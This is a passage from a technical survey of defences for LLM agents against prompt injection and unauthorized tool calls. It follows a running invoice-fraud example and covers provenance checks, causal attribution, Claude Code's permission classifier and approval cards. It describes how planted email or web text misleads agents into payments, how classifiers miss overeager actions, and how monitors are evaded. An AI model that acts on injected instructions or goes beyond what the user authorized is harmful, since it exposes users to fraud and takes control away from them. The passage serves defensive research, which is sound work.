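Their weaker rule allows inputs to change if the action passes a fresh test against the current evidence, policy and authority. The test has to consider all the inputs together. Suppose an agent wants to order 50 units, the firm already has 20 on order, and the limit is 100. The order is still acceptable if only the existing orders rise, to 45, making the total 95, or if only the limit falls, to 80, since the total is still 70. If both change, the total of 95 exceeds the limit of 80, but separate checks of each change would miss this.

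The weaker rule shows only that the action is acceptable now. The model might have chosen a different action if it had seen the new information.

In Case 5, both rules would catch a changed account, but the strict rule would also stop the payment after a harmless change to anything else the agent had read from Birch's record.

The outcome of Case 2 depends on how the developer describes the fraudulent email to the system. If the input is the email's text, the strict rule allows the payment because the text has not changed. If the input is the claim that this is Birch's current account, the system must refuse the payment unless someone entitled to confirm the claim does so. Someone still has to decide which description applies, and He and Yu do not offer their system as a general defence against prompt injection.

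They tested a prototype on a PostgreSQL database, running 28 scripted scenarios 100 times each. It added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, which is small compared with the simulated agents' average thinking time of 1.4 seconds. When inputs changed in 20 per cent of transactions, 80.1 per cent of all transactions committed under the strict rule and 92.8 per cent under the weaker rule.

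He and Yu report the correct outcome in every scenario, but one result for the weaker rule is wrong as described. The prototype accepted an order for 60 units when 45 were already on order and the limit was 80. The paper justifies this by stating that 60 + 45 ≤ 80, but the total is 105. Either the prototype accepted an invalid order or the paper misdescribes the scenario.

### The cost of refusing harmless commits

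A strict check can prevent a lot of useful work. In their database tests, Zheng and colleagues compared the version check and the predicate check, which covers only the relevant facts, with an even stricter check that blocked the action if anything in the database had changed.

The table shows how often each check led to a safe, completed task. The scripted tests include many changes that made the action unsafe, so a check that correctly refused those actions could not score 100 per cent. In the busy database, 16 other programs kept making changes, 70 per cent of which were harmless, and the agent paused for 0.3 seconds before acting.

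| What the check compares | Blocked after harmless changes (%) | Safely completed, scripted tests (%) | Safely completed, busy database (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0 | 74.4 | 77.8 |
| The record's version | 80 | 38.1 | 33.5 |
| The whole database | 100 | 29.0 | 3.5 |

All three checks took a fraction of a millisecond, so their main drawback is the work they reject. They would probably reject more in a transaction that spans two turns, since far more can change while a user thinks about a reply than in 0.3 seconds.

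Checking the relevant facts is harder when they are stored in different places. In one test, an agent was allowed to delete a file only if nothing else referred to it, and a separate table listed the references. Adding this condition to the delete command worked if the reference was already in the table. But when another program was adding a reference at the same moment, the agent wrongly deleted the file in all 100 trials. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first eliminated the error and raised the typical deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. A payment agent would face the same problem if another department kept the list of suspended suppliers. Everyone who changes that list would have to follow the same locking rule.

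### A serializable history can still serve an attacker

Isolation theory is about the order of concurrent changes, and it assumes that whoever submits a transaction intends its effects. In Case 2, the fraudulent payment may be the only transaction running. The fraudster then gets the money even though the history is serializable, since there are no other transactions to order it against.

Mohammadi and colleagues demonstrated this limit with 22 transactions that were technically sound but should not have gone ahead. Atomix committed all of them. It committed none after the researchers added a check on the meaning of each transaction, but developers have to write that check themselves.

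For the Birch payment, the check could be the comparison with the supplier records, but that also rejects a genuine change of bank. Better transaction control cannot solve this problem. He and Yu prove that if a valid and an invalid action look identical to a system, it can always refuse the invalid one only if it always refuses the valid one too, because any sequence of random choices that leads it to accept one also leads it to accept the other.

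If a genuine notice from Birch and a perfect forgery give the system exactly the same information, it cannot pay on genuine notices without sometimes paying on such forgeries. To tell them apart, it needs information that the fraudster cannot supply, such as confirmation through a phone number the firm already had for Birch.

By the same proof, a harness that keeps no record of what it displayed cannot reliably refuse the payment in Case 2 and still allow it in Case 3.

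### Removing a rejected plan from the agent's context

Cancelling a payment may leave the email, the proposal and the agent's reasoning in the conversation history, and the agent may propose the payment again in the next turn. If the proposal now includes the account number, Case 2 becomes Case 3, and the user may approve the fraudulent payment.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often agents retry an action that is no longer safe. They used 1,839 blocked actions from four small open models and varied what the system told the agent.

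| What the agent learned after the block | Tried the unsafe action again (%) |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2 |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6 |
| A required condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2 |
| Which condition had failed, with its current value | 1.6 |

A clear explanation therefore helps a great deal, at least with these models. But the tests used ordinary changes, and no attacker used text to urge the agent to continue.

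The data-analysis agent in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) goes further and removes failed attempts altogether. It works in short cycles of exploring, running code and checking the result. If a cycle fails its check, the agent keeps the attempt out of both its memory and its shared workspace. On a set of environmental data tasks, it scored 90.0 per cent with this separation and 78.3 per cent without it, though scores varied considerably between runs. The failures were accidental, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks.

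He and Yu's system prevents a related error by treating the agent's beliefs about an action's result as tentative until the database confirms the commit. If a payment to Birch fails, the agent cannot go on believing that it has paid. The system does not remove the agent's earlier belief that Birch has a new account.

A full cascading abort would use the lineage record to find everything derived from the email, including the proposal, the agent's reasoning and any saved notes, and remove it from the model's input. CausalArmor, a defence against prompt injection, removes contaminated reasoning for much the same reason. But the user has already read the proposal and may ask why the payment did not go through. If the harness has deleted every trace of the proposal, the agent will not know what the user means. The harness could instead use ordinary code to write a short note that it refused a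 payment to Birch because the account did not match the supplier records.

The fraudulent email also remains in the mailbox, where the agent will find it the next time it searches for unpaid invoices. The harness therefore has to mark the email itself as rejected and keep that mark for later conversations.

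## Checking an action against the user's own words

Transactions, capabilities and commit-time checks all need an accurate record of what the user permitted. A system could ask the user before every consequential action, but it would have to ask often. Several designs from 2026 instead infer the user's permissions from messages that an attacker could not have written, then check each proposed tool call against them.

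### Checking where each argument came from

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, describe AuthGraph, which compares a graph of what the agent should do with a graph of what it did. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and nothing else. It writes an authorization graph, which lists the tools the agent should need, in order, and a permitted source for each argument that affects security.
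2. The agent does the task in the usual way, reading whatever it needs.
3. Another model turns the agent's actual run into a second graph, which records where each decision seems to have come from. This model reads untrusted content, so an injection may mislead it.
4. A checker goes through both graphs together. It looks for tools that the plan doesn't include and for arguments that didn't come from their permitted source.

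For the last check, the checker searches the original tool output instead of relying on the second graph, so misleading the model that draws that graph does not help an attacker at this step.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel. The plan requires the flight code to come from the flight search, but an attacker has put a false code in a hotel listing. The agent calls the right booking tool with the false code. The checker doesn't find the code in the flight results, so it blocks the booking.

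With GPT-4o as the agent, AuthGraph lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40 to 1 per cent, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79 to 76 per cent. On AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks, attack success fell from 39 to 2 per cent and task completion from 53 to 51 per cent. Task completion on AgentDyn fell further with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, from 50 to 37 per cent. Removing the source check raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 18 per cent.

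Some requests, such as "reply to the urgent emails", don't contain enough information for a full plan. For these, AuthGraph shows the planning model the relevant tool output and lets it extend the plan using only tools it listed in advance. The planner's context then includes untrusted tool output, so an attacker can try to influence how the agent uses the permitted tools.

AuthGraph could also miss the Birch fraud if the user asked the agent to pay the Birch invoice in the mailbox. The plan would have to let the account number come from the mailbox search, which returns both the genuine invoice and the fraudulent email, so AuthGraph would accept either number. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases, along with any in which the user tells the agent to act on what it reads. They argue that the user chose to trust the source, so the agent hasn't exceeded its authority. That is persuasive for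 a file the user named, but less so for a mailbox that anyone can write to. About 40 per cent of AgentDyn's tasks explicitly delegate decisions in this way, so the exclusion covers a common way of using agents.

### Checking the value against the request

A permitted source can also supply a value that the user didn't choose. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager", but the agent mistakenly takes the legal team's address from the company directory. Nobody has injected anything and the directory is trustworthy, so a provenance check accepts the address. The Birch agent could make the same mistake by choosing one of the other 39 genuine accounts in the supplier records.

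Their system, IntentFlow, first turns the request into an intent contract, a structured list of the action and the recipients, files or other targets that the user authorized. A directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into exact values. IntentFlow then checks each argument that determines whom or what a call affects. If v is the value of argument a, I is the contract and P is the provenance policy, the argument is safe only if

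IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

Before the tool runs, IntentFlow also confirms that the call is still the one it approved.

The researchers tested this on 50 tasks in which the wrong value came from a trusted source and 50 harmless tasks. Their version of CaMeL's check accepted a value only if it appeared word for word in the request.

| Check | Wrong values accepted | Harmless tasks allowed |
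|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| CaMeL-style | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

In a broader set of 200 attacks, 50.5 per cent succeeded against provenance alone and 12.0 per cent against IntentFlow. The 24 attacks that succeeded against IntentFlow all changed the content of a message, event or file, which it barely restricts. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, file paths and similar arguments succeeded against it.

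These results depend on correct contracts, which the benchmark supplied. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the contracts, none of 400 decisions changed. However, Ameur and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is too easy on this step to show that the contracts were accurate. They also specified by hand which arguments needed the strict check. In a separate test, an automatic method missed 25.9 per cent of such arguments.

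For payments, the supplier records could serve as the directory. If the user typed "pay Birch 4,200 euros", the contract would contain Birch's real account, and IntentFlow would reject the new one. This is the best protection any of these designs offers against the Birch fraud, but it requires the user to name the payee. IntentFlow also accepts most values that the user typed, even if an injected document contains them too, so in Case 4 it would allow the payment without a warning unless the developer protected account numbers more strictly.

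### Measuring what caused the action

AuthGraph and IntentFlow both need a description of what the user permitted. Causal attribution avoids the need for one by testing how the agent's decision changes when part of its input is removed or weakened. If the agent would still make a payment without having seen an email, the email probably didn't cause the payment.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply this test whenever an agent proposes a consequential action. For each part X of the input C, they calculate how much X supports the action Y:

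Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of proposing a certain payment. Without the user's request the chance is 40 per cent, and without the email it is 0.1 per cent. The request scores log 2, or about 0.7, and the email scores log 800, or about 6.7. CausalArmor divides each score by the length of the action's text and flags the email if

Δ_email > Δ_request − τ

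At the default setting, τ = 0, the check flags any untrusted text that supports the action more than the user's request does. Raising τ makes it flag more text. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities, so a smaller open model calculates them.

CausalArmor then has another model remove instructions from the flagged text while keeping the facts. It also substitutes a short placeholder for the reasoning the agent wrote after reading that text, because the agent may otherwise repeat the attacker's plan from that reasoning. The agent then decides again. Across the models and attacks in the paper's AgentDojo tests, 0.29 per cent of attacks succeeded when CausalArmor replaced the reasoning and 1.75 per cent when it didn't.

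Kim and colleagues also derive a bound on the chance of any malicious action in T steps, if m such actions are possible:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × m × e^−(β+γ)

β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when there is no untrusted text, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours that action over a malicious one. With 20 steps, five possible malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.5 per cent. The bound applies only if cleaning removes the text's support for the attacker's action. In the Birch email, the harmful part is an account number presented as a fact, which the cleaning model might well keep.

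*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent at each step with the external text rewritten to keep its information but weaken any instructions in it. It keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed so that the second run can't drift onto a different plan. If the agent no longer proposes roughly the same call, AttriGuard blocks the original. No standard attack succeeded against it, but it used about twice the tokens and reduced task completion by 3 per cent. Attackers who knew the defence and could refine their text against it succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5 to 82.0 per cent for other defences.

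Delayed execution complicates both tests. If the email in Case 1 plants a condition that makes "thanks" trigger the payment, removing either the email or the "thanks" would prevent the payment, so CausalArmor could give them similar scores. AttriGuard should do better here, because weakening the email stops "thanks" from triggering the payment.

In Case 2, AttriGuard keeps the agent's proposal as part of the history. The second run would contain the proposal, the user's "yes, go ahead" and probably the account number, so it would probably produce the same payment. If CausalArmor hides everything the agent wrote after reading the email, the "yes" has nothing to refer to, but if it hides only private reasoning, the attacker's plan remains in the reply.

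### Influence without permission

A more general objection is that an action can depend on untrusted text and still be exactly what the user wanted. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influence Is Not Authority* with 24 matched cases, using their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's score. In one example, the user asks for a transfer to Alice, and either the user supplies her account number or the agent looks it up with a legitimate banking tool. The payment and the user's permission are the same in both versions.

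The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases when the value came from the tool, by an average of 1.18 with one scoring model and 1.01 with another. When the researchers instead kept the tool and changed the recipient to someone the user hadn't authorized, the score moved by only 0.53 and 0.46. The score therefore responded more to a harmless lookup than to an unauthorized action. A threshold that flagged no authorized action in the study caught only 25.0 per cent of unauthorized ones with the first model and 37.5 per cent with the second.

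In 240 runs with authorized actions and 240 with unauthorized ones, AttriGuard blocked 47.1 per cent of the authorized actions and 36.3 per cent of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard automatically accepts a call that exactly matches one from its second run. Unauthorized calls matched more often than authorized ones, so fewer of them reached its closer review. Among the calls that did, it blocked unauthorized ones more often.

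The cases were constructed, so the rates don't show how often the problem would occur in practice. AttriGuard also helped when Ahad and colleagues let the agent continue after a block. In 14 tasks with conflicting external text, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3 per cent of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9 per cent with it. Influence is therefore useful for flagging actions that need closer examination, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the user permitted them.

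*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system, SARA, that makes this separation explicit. SARA records which actions and values came from external text, and the agent may act on them only if the user's request separately supports them. Repetition doesn't count as support, so an account number from an email is still unsupported after the agent repeats it in a reply. In the four main tests, at most 0.63 per cent of attacks succeeded. But SARA keeps its records for only one user request and clears them when the task ends, so in the Birch example it could lose the link between the account number and the email before the user says "yes".

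### Claude Code's permission classifier

Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a check of this kind in ordinary work. A second model, the classifier, replaces most permission prompts, which people tend to approve out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's replies or the tools' results. Before a command runs, the classifier judges whether it is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorized it.

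Anthropic left tool results out of the classifier's input because injected text enters through them. It also left out the agent's replies because an agent can persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user implicitly approved an action earlier. Adding both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

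Because of this choice, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. In the Birch example, it couldn't tell whether an account number came from the supplier records or from an email.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter allows most commands, and a slower review reconsiders those that the filter flags.

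| Errors (%) | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6 | 17 |
| Data theft missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8 | 5.7 |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user permitted. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

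In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent to the action. For instance, a user may have written "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that was worth its side effects. The problem persists even when the classifier reads only trusted text, because it still has to judge how much the user's words authorise.

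Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation sets a stricter standard. To allow a blocked action, the user's message must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action, while a prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it. However, the classifier rereads prohibitions from the conversation each time, so one can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it.

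The classifier's input now also includes the project's instruction file and facts that the harness establishes, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that such context helped. After outside testers found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more information about its environment, and the miss rate on the testers' attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a separate study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of 1,053 dangerous commands.

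The same article reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works.

### Working out what "yes" refers to

These checks are easiest to apply when the user's message makes sense on its own. A reply such as "yes" or "the second one" can't be interpreted without the agent's previous message, which the agent may have written after reading an attacker's email. A system can leave the agent's message out of the check, include it, or replace it with a record of what the harness displayed to the user.

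Leaving it out keeps the checker's input clean. In Case 2, AuthGraph's planning model would receive "yes, go ahead" and have no payment to plan. IntentFlow's contract would name no account. Claude Code's classifier should also refuse, since the message names no action. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) derives permissions from the user's request alone and issues them separately for each task, so an earlier approval can't authorize a later action. But the meaning of a "yes" depends entirely on an earlier exchange.

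These systems would be right to refuse the payment in Case 2, but without a record of what the user saw, they would also refuse it in Case 3. A reply such as "the second one" would fail too, so the user would have to type the full instruction. If the user copied an account number from the agent's reply, it would then count as the user's own words, as it does in CaMeL.

If the checker also sees the agent's reply, it can tell what the user's "yes" referred to and could allow Case 3. In Case 2, a careful checker would detect that the reply didn't contain the account number, but a careless one might allow the payment because the user agreed to pay Birch. The reply can also mislead the checker, for example by falsely stating that the user has already confirmed the new account by phone. The text of a reply is also poor evidence of what the user took in, as SafeBreach's attack on Gemini showed.

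The remaining option is the kind of stored proposal that would let CaMeL's planner follow "the second one", with a note of which fields the harness displayed:

```
proposal: 2 of 3
payee: Birch (displayed)
amount: 4,200 euros (displayed)
account: new account (not displayed)
account source: unverified email
```

The checker would read this record and the user's messages, but not the agent's prose. It would refuse the payment in Case 2 because the user's "yes" covers only the displayed fields. It could allow the payment in Case 3.

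| Case | Reply left out | Reply included | Record of the display | Did the user authorize it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | Refuse, unless the reply misleads the checker | Refuse | No |
| 2 | Refuse | May allow | Refuse | No |
| 3 | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Yes |
| 4 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Yes |

Only the record gives the right answer in all four cases, provided the harness builds it carefully. The harness has to display the proposal from the record, because the model could describe the payment differently in a reply it writes freely. Each field needs a strict format, or an attacker could write "Birch, already approved by the user" as the payee's name. And if the reply contains another question, as in the attacks on Gemini, the harness can't assume that "yes" answers the one about the payment.

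A model may still have to interpret replies such as "yes, but wait until Friday". It would work from the user's words and a few restricted fields, which give an attacker little opportunity to persuade it. The record doesn't reveal the fraud in Cases 3 and 4, although it shows that the account in Case 3 came from an unverified email.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), an agent that plans each task before it reads any tool output, comes closest to this design. In the paper's example, a user asks on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA has stored Monday's results with their integrity labels, and it shows Tuesday's planning model only a description of each one. The planning model can refer to the invoice without reading it. When a later request needed a stored result, SPA retrieved it in 95.4 per cent of cases without its information-flow checks and 89.9 per cent with them.

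The descriptions let the planner identify what a stored result is, but they don't show which details the user saw. The checker in Cases 2 and 3 needs that information to determine whether the user approved the payment. SPA's integrity rule would probably block the payment in both cases, because the account number comes from untrusted content. However, in tests with several requests, the rule lowered the share of completed tasks from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent, mainly because so many legitimate tasks rely on outside data.

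### Tests that include a later message

Most of the results for these defences come from tests in which the user writes only once.

| Defence | Does the user write again during the test? |
|---|---|
| AuthGraph | No |
| IntentFlow | No |
| AttriGuard | No |
| CausalArmor | Yes, in one of its two benchmarks |
| Claude Code's classifier | Yes, in at least some of the real sessions |
| SPA | Yes, with further requests |

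CausalArmor's second benchmark, DoomArena, uses 115 shop tasks in which a simulated customer talks to the agent. The attacker can follow the conversation and plant text in the product catalogue that fits what has been said. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor lowered the attack success rate from 88.9 to 3.7 per cent, while the completion rate without attacks fell only from 73.6 to 71.0 per cent. Kim and colleagues note that CaMeL and two other defences can't run in this conversational setting. The results are encouraging, but they don't separate attacks that waited for the customer's agreement from those that acted at once.

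Some of the classifier's misses involved earlier approvals, so Anthropic's real sessions evidently included them, but there is no separate error rate for short replies. In SPA's tests, each new message asks for another task, which may use earlier results, so the tests don't cover a user who says "yes" to a proposal.

The assumption of a single request also affects investigations after an attack. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a harmful tool call back to the text that caused it, and finds the right entry point 94.2 per cent of the time. It searches the log backwards from the call to the nearest user message. In Case 1 that message is "thanks", and the agent read the fraudulent email before it, so the search would stop before reaching the email.

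A test of the Birch problem would need pairs of conversations that end in the same "yes" and the same payment and differ only in whether the agent's reply showed the account number.

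## Asking the user again

Re-authorization means deciding afresh, before commit, whether the user permits an action. A system can infer the answer from the user's earlier words, or it can ask. When it asks, the user's "yes" can cover only what the question revealed. For the answer to count as authorization, a confirmation has to do four things:

- show the exact effect, including every detail that determines who receives what
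- take its wording from trusted code, because an agent that has read a hostile email may misdescribe the action
- name the source of each value that came from neither the user nor a trusted record
- bind the answer to what it displayed, so that the approval covers that effect and nothing else

### Turning Case 2 into Case 3

The agent's reply in Case 2 does none of these things. The table compares it with a confirmation that does all four.

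| Field | Agent's reply in Case 2 | New confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Birch | Birch, as named in the supplier records |
| Amount | 4,200 euros | 4,200 euros, from the emailed invoice |
| Account to pay | Not shown | The new number in full, from an email with an unverified sender |
| Account on record | Not shown | Birch's existing number in full, marked as different |
| User's earlier request | Not shown | The request for a summary, word for word |
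| How to approve | Any agreement typed in the chat | A button that approves this payment only |

The harness fills in these fields from the stored payment and its provenance record. Any explanation from the agent goes in a separate box marked unverified. A typed "yes" could replace the button, provided there is no other question on the screen.

If the user approves, Case 2 becomes Case 3, and the payment is authorized. Unlike in the original Case 3, the user has also seen the number on record, which a fraudster who can only send email cannot change.

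### Effect binding and trusted rendering

Kodathala and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Agent Step-Up (ASU), around a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent:

1. The agent requests an action, and the gateway converts the request into a standard description of the effect.
2. The gateway draws an approval card from that description and shows it on the user's phone.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a code computed from the description, using a key that the agent cannot reach.
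4. The gateway runs the description it stored. If the agent has since sent different arguments, the gateway refuses.

Slightly simplified, the signed code is

code = SHA-256(SHA-256(effect), approval number, one-time number)

so a signature for one payment does not fit another. Using Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, the researchers proved that any action that runs under an approval is one the user approved. The proof assumes that the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the user can register the phone's key, and that the page shows the card belonging to the code it asks the phone to sign. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

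Binding and rendering stop different attacks. In simulations, attackers who changed, repeated or extended an action after approval always succeeded if the approval did not name the effect, and never succeeded against ASU. Binding does not help if the user approves the wrong effect. In 609 AgentDojo pairings, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. With a simulated approver who compared the card with the task, 54 per cent of these attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the card and 3 per cent when the gateway did. The gateway's policy had allowed that 3 per cent without asking for approval.

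Leaving details off the approval card lets more attacks through, even if the agent is honest. When the card showed only the payee and amount, as in Case 2, 20 per cent of attacks got past a simulated approver that sometimes missed differences, compared with 6 per cent for the full card. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar weakness in the sample approval card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The card shows a name that the merchant chose, while the user's signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same.

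The approvers in these tests were either simulations or language models, which some products already use to review actions. In one example, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an outsider without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the gateway's card. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30 per cent from the description and 98 per cent from the card. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests when shown the card, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. Without those objections, the figure would be about 2 per cent.

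The card does not help an approver who believes the agent's explanation beside it. With a simulated approver who did, the success rate stayed at 54 per cent, then fell to 5 per cent when the researchers removed the explanation. The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the agent's own computer, though the researchers did not test tampering with that computer's display. An agent that sent many requests in the hope that one would be approved succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of runs, despite limits on how often it could ask.

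### Consent integrity for commands and web pages

Xiaoqi Weng's 2026 paper on coding agents calls the underlying goal "consent integrity", meaning that what the user approves is what executes. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes Weng's proposal, in which a program intercepts each low-level command, works out what it does and writes the approval request from the result. Weng's prototype depends on a trustworthy display but does not include one, and it asked for approval too often in tests on collections of commands.

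The approval can only be as complete as the program's analysis. In Wang's tests, a repository script made an approved command save extra files, and an analyser that read only the command would have missed that script. Payments are easier to analyse because they have few fields. But if the payment tool takes a supplier's name and looks up the account itself, the harness has to do that lookup before it can show the user where the money will go.

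Irshad and colleagues apply the same idea to browser agents. In one example, a web page has a button labelled "Save draft" that actually transfers 5,000 to an attacker. If the confirmation relied on the label, the user would see a request to save a draft. The Verifiable Action Card instead reads the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own interface, where the page cannot alter it, and "Deny" is the default. The card also marks whether the recipient and amount came from the user's instruction or from the page. When the browser submits the form, the system compares both values with the approved ones and stops if either has changed.

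The researchers tested this on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Attacks succeeded in 78 per cent of runs with no confirmation, 72 per cent with a confirmation based on the page's labels and none with the card. Legitimate tasks succeeded in 77 to 80 per cent of runs in all three conditions. But the simulated user refused every action that the card marked as high risk. The attempted attacks therefore failed because the card marked them, except where the page changed the recipient after approval. The comparison at submission stopped those attacks. It is unknown how many people would heed the mark.

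Two categories of source are also too few for the Birch payment. If the user says "pay Birch", neither the genuine account number nor the fraudulent one appears in the instruction, so both would probably get the same warning. To be useful, the card has to show whether the account number came from the supplier records or from an unverified email.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An accurate card for one action can still leave out what makes the action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file's name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can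 see the problem.

The paper's Cumulative Consent Ledger records each tool call and tracks which files derive from which sources, without relying on the agent's account. Its approval screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states the combined result in a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The screen also shows when part of the record is missing.

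The ledger would also help if the Birch agent had first copied the fraudulent account number into the supplier records, because it would trace the number back to the email.

The system can also use the same record to block actions without asking the user. In tests with two small open models, agents carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. These counts fell to 6 and 7 when the system blocked any action that broke the user's restriction or lacked a complete record. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When records were incomplete, blocking disrupted harmless tasks much more, and their completion rate fell to 76.7 per cent.

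### PerMIT's gate for remembered values

An agent with long-term memory may need the user to confirm something it read weeks ago. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that treats only what the user typed or confirmed as trusted. It stores everything else, including all tool output, as untrusted. The main model receives an opaque handle in place of untrusted text, while a separate model with no tools searches the text itself.

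In the paper's example, the user types a dentist's phone number. The agent searches the web for the dentist, and one result contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email their sister the dentist's number. The agent retrieves something from memory to put in the message, but can see only a handle. When the agent calls the email tool with the handle, a confirmation gate shows the user the exact text, where it came from and the user's request. The user can reject the text if it is the planted instruction or accept it if it is the phone number. If the user accepts, the system stores a new trusted copy for use with the email tool, and the original stays untrusted.

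Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees about this design, with the central parts checked in Lean:

- Action Integrity: every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed, or one the user accepted, character for character, for that tool.
- Reasoning Integrity: untrusted text can influence the agent only through what the gate and other displays show, and through the user's decisions about it.

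They state the second guarantee by comparing two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same user input, trusted memory and random choices but different untrusted text:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the complete record of displays and decisions, and Beh is what the agent does. If the screens are the same, the agent behaves the same way, whatever the hidden text contains. The proofs assume that the displays are faithful. Action Integrity also assumes that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool. Neither guarantee implies that an accepted value is correct.

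For the Birch payment, PerMIT would turn Case 2 into Case 3 automatically. The agent could not read the fraudulent account number, so its payment call would contain a handle instead, and the gate would show the user the number. In Case 4 the gate would not open, because the user typed the number, but it would open if the user had pasted it, since PerMIT treats pasted text as untrusted. This closes a gap in CaMeL, which treats a number copied from the agent's reply as the user's own.

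PerMIT has a gap too, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Once the user has accepted a value for a tool, the agent may use it with that tool again without asking. The approval does not record the task, the time, the other arguments or the value's position in the call. Suppose the user types "60,000" in a question about the firm's bank balance, and later accepts Birch's account number for one payment of 4,200 euros. The agent could then pay Birch 60,000 euros without another confirmation, because PerMIT checks each value separately and accepts both. An error by the agent could cause this, as could text the user had released earlier, but hidden text could not.

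PerMIT reuses approvals to reduce the number of questions, so the user has to approve each value at most once per tool. Louck's memory system instead requires a new, single-use authorization for each action. That is safer for payments, but PerMIT's rule is better suited to information the user often sends to people, such as a phone number.

In tests on Trojan Hippo, no attacks succeeded when a language model made the gate's decisions. But at most 10 per cent succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, so most attacks had failed before the decision mattered. Models that checked their own requests also refused 9 to 14 per cent of harmless ones. Jiang and colleagues did not test the gate with people.

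### How well people check

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are for safe commands, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. To measure how well people check the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

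The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

Combining human review with the classifier would also have helped little. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

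Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results when it announced that the classifier would replace most prompts by default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. The comparison also omits how often the testers refused harmless commands. But modest differences in care can't explain so large a gap.

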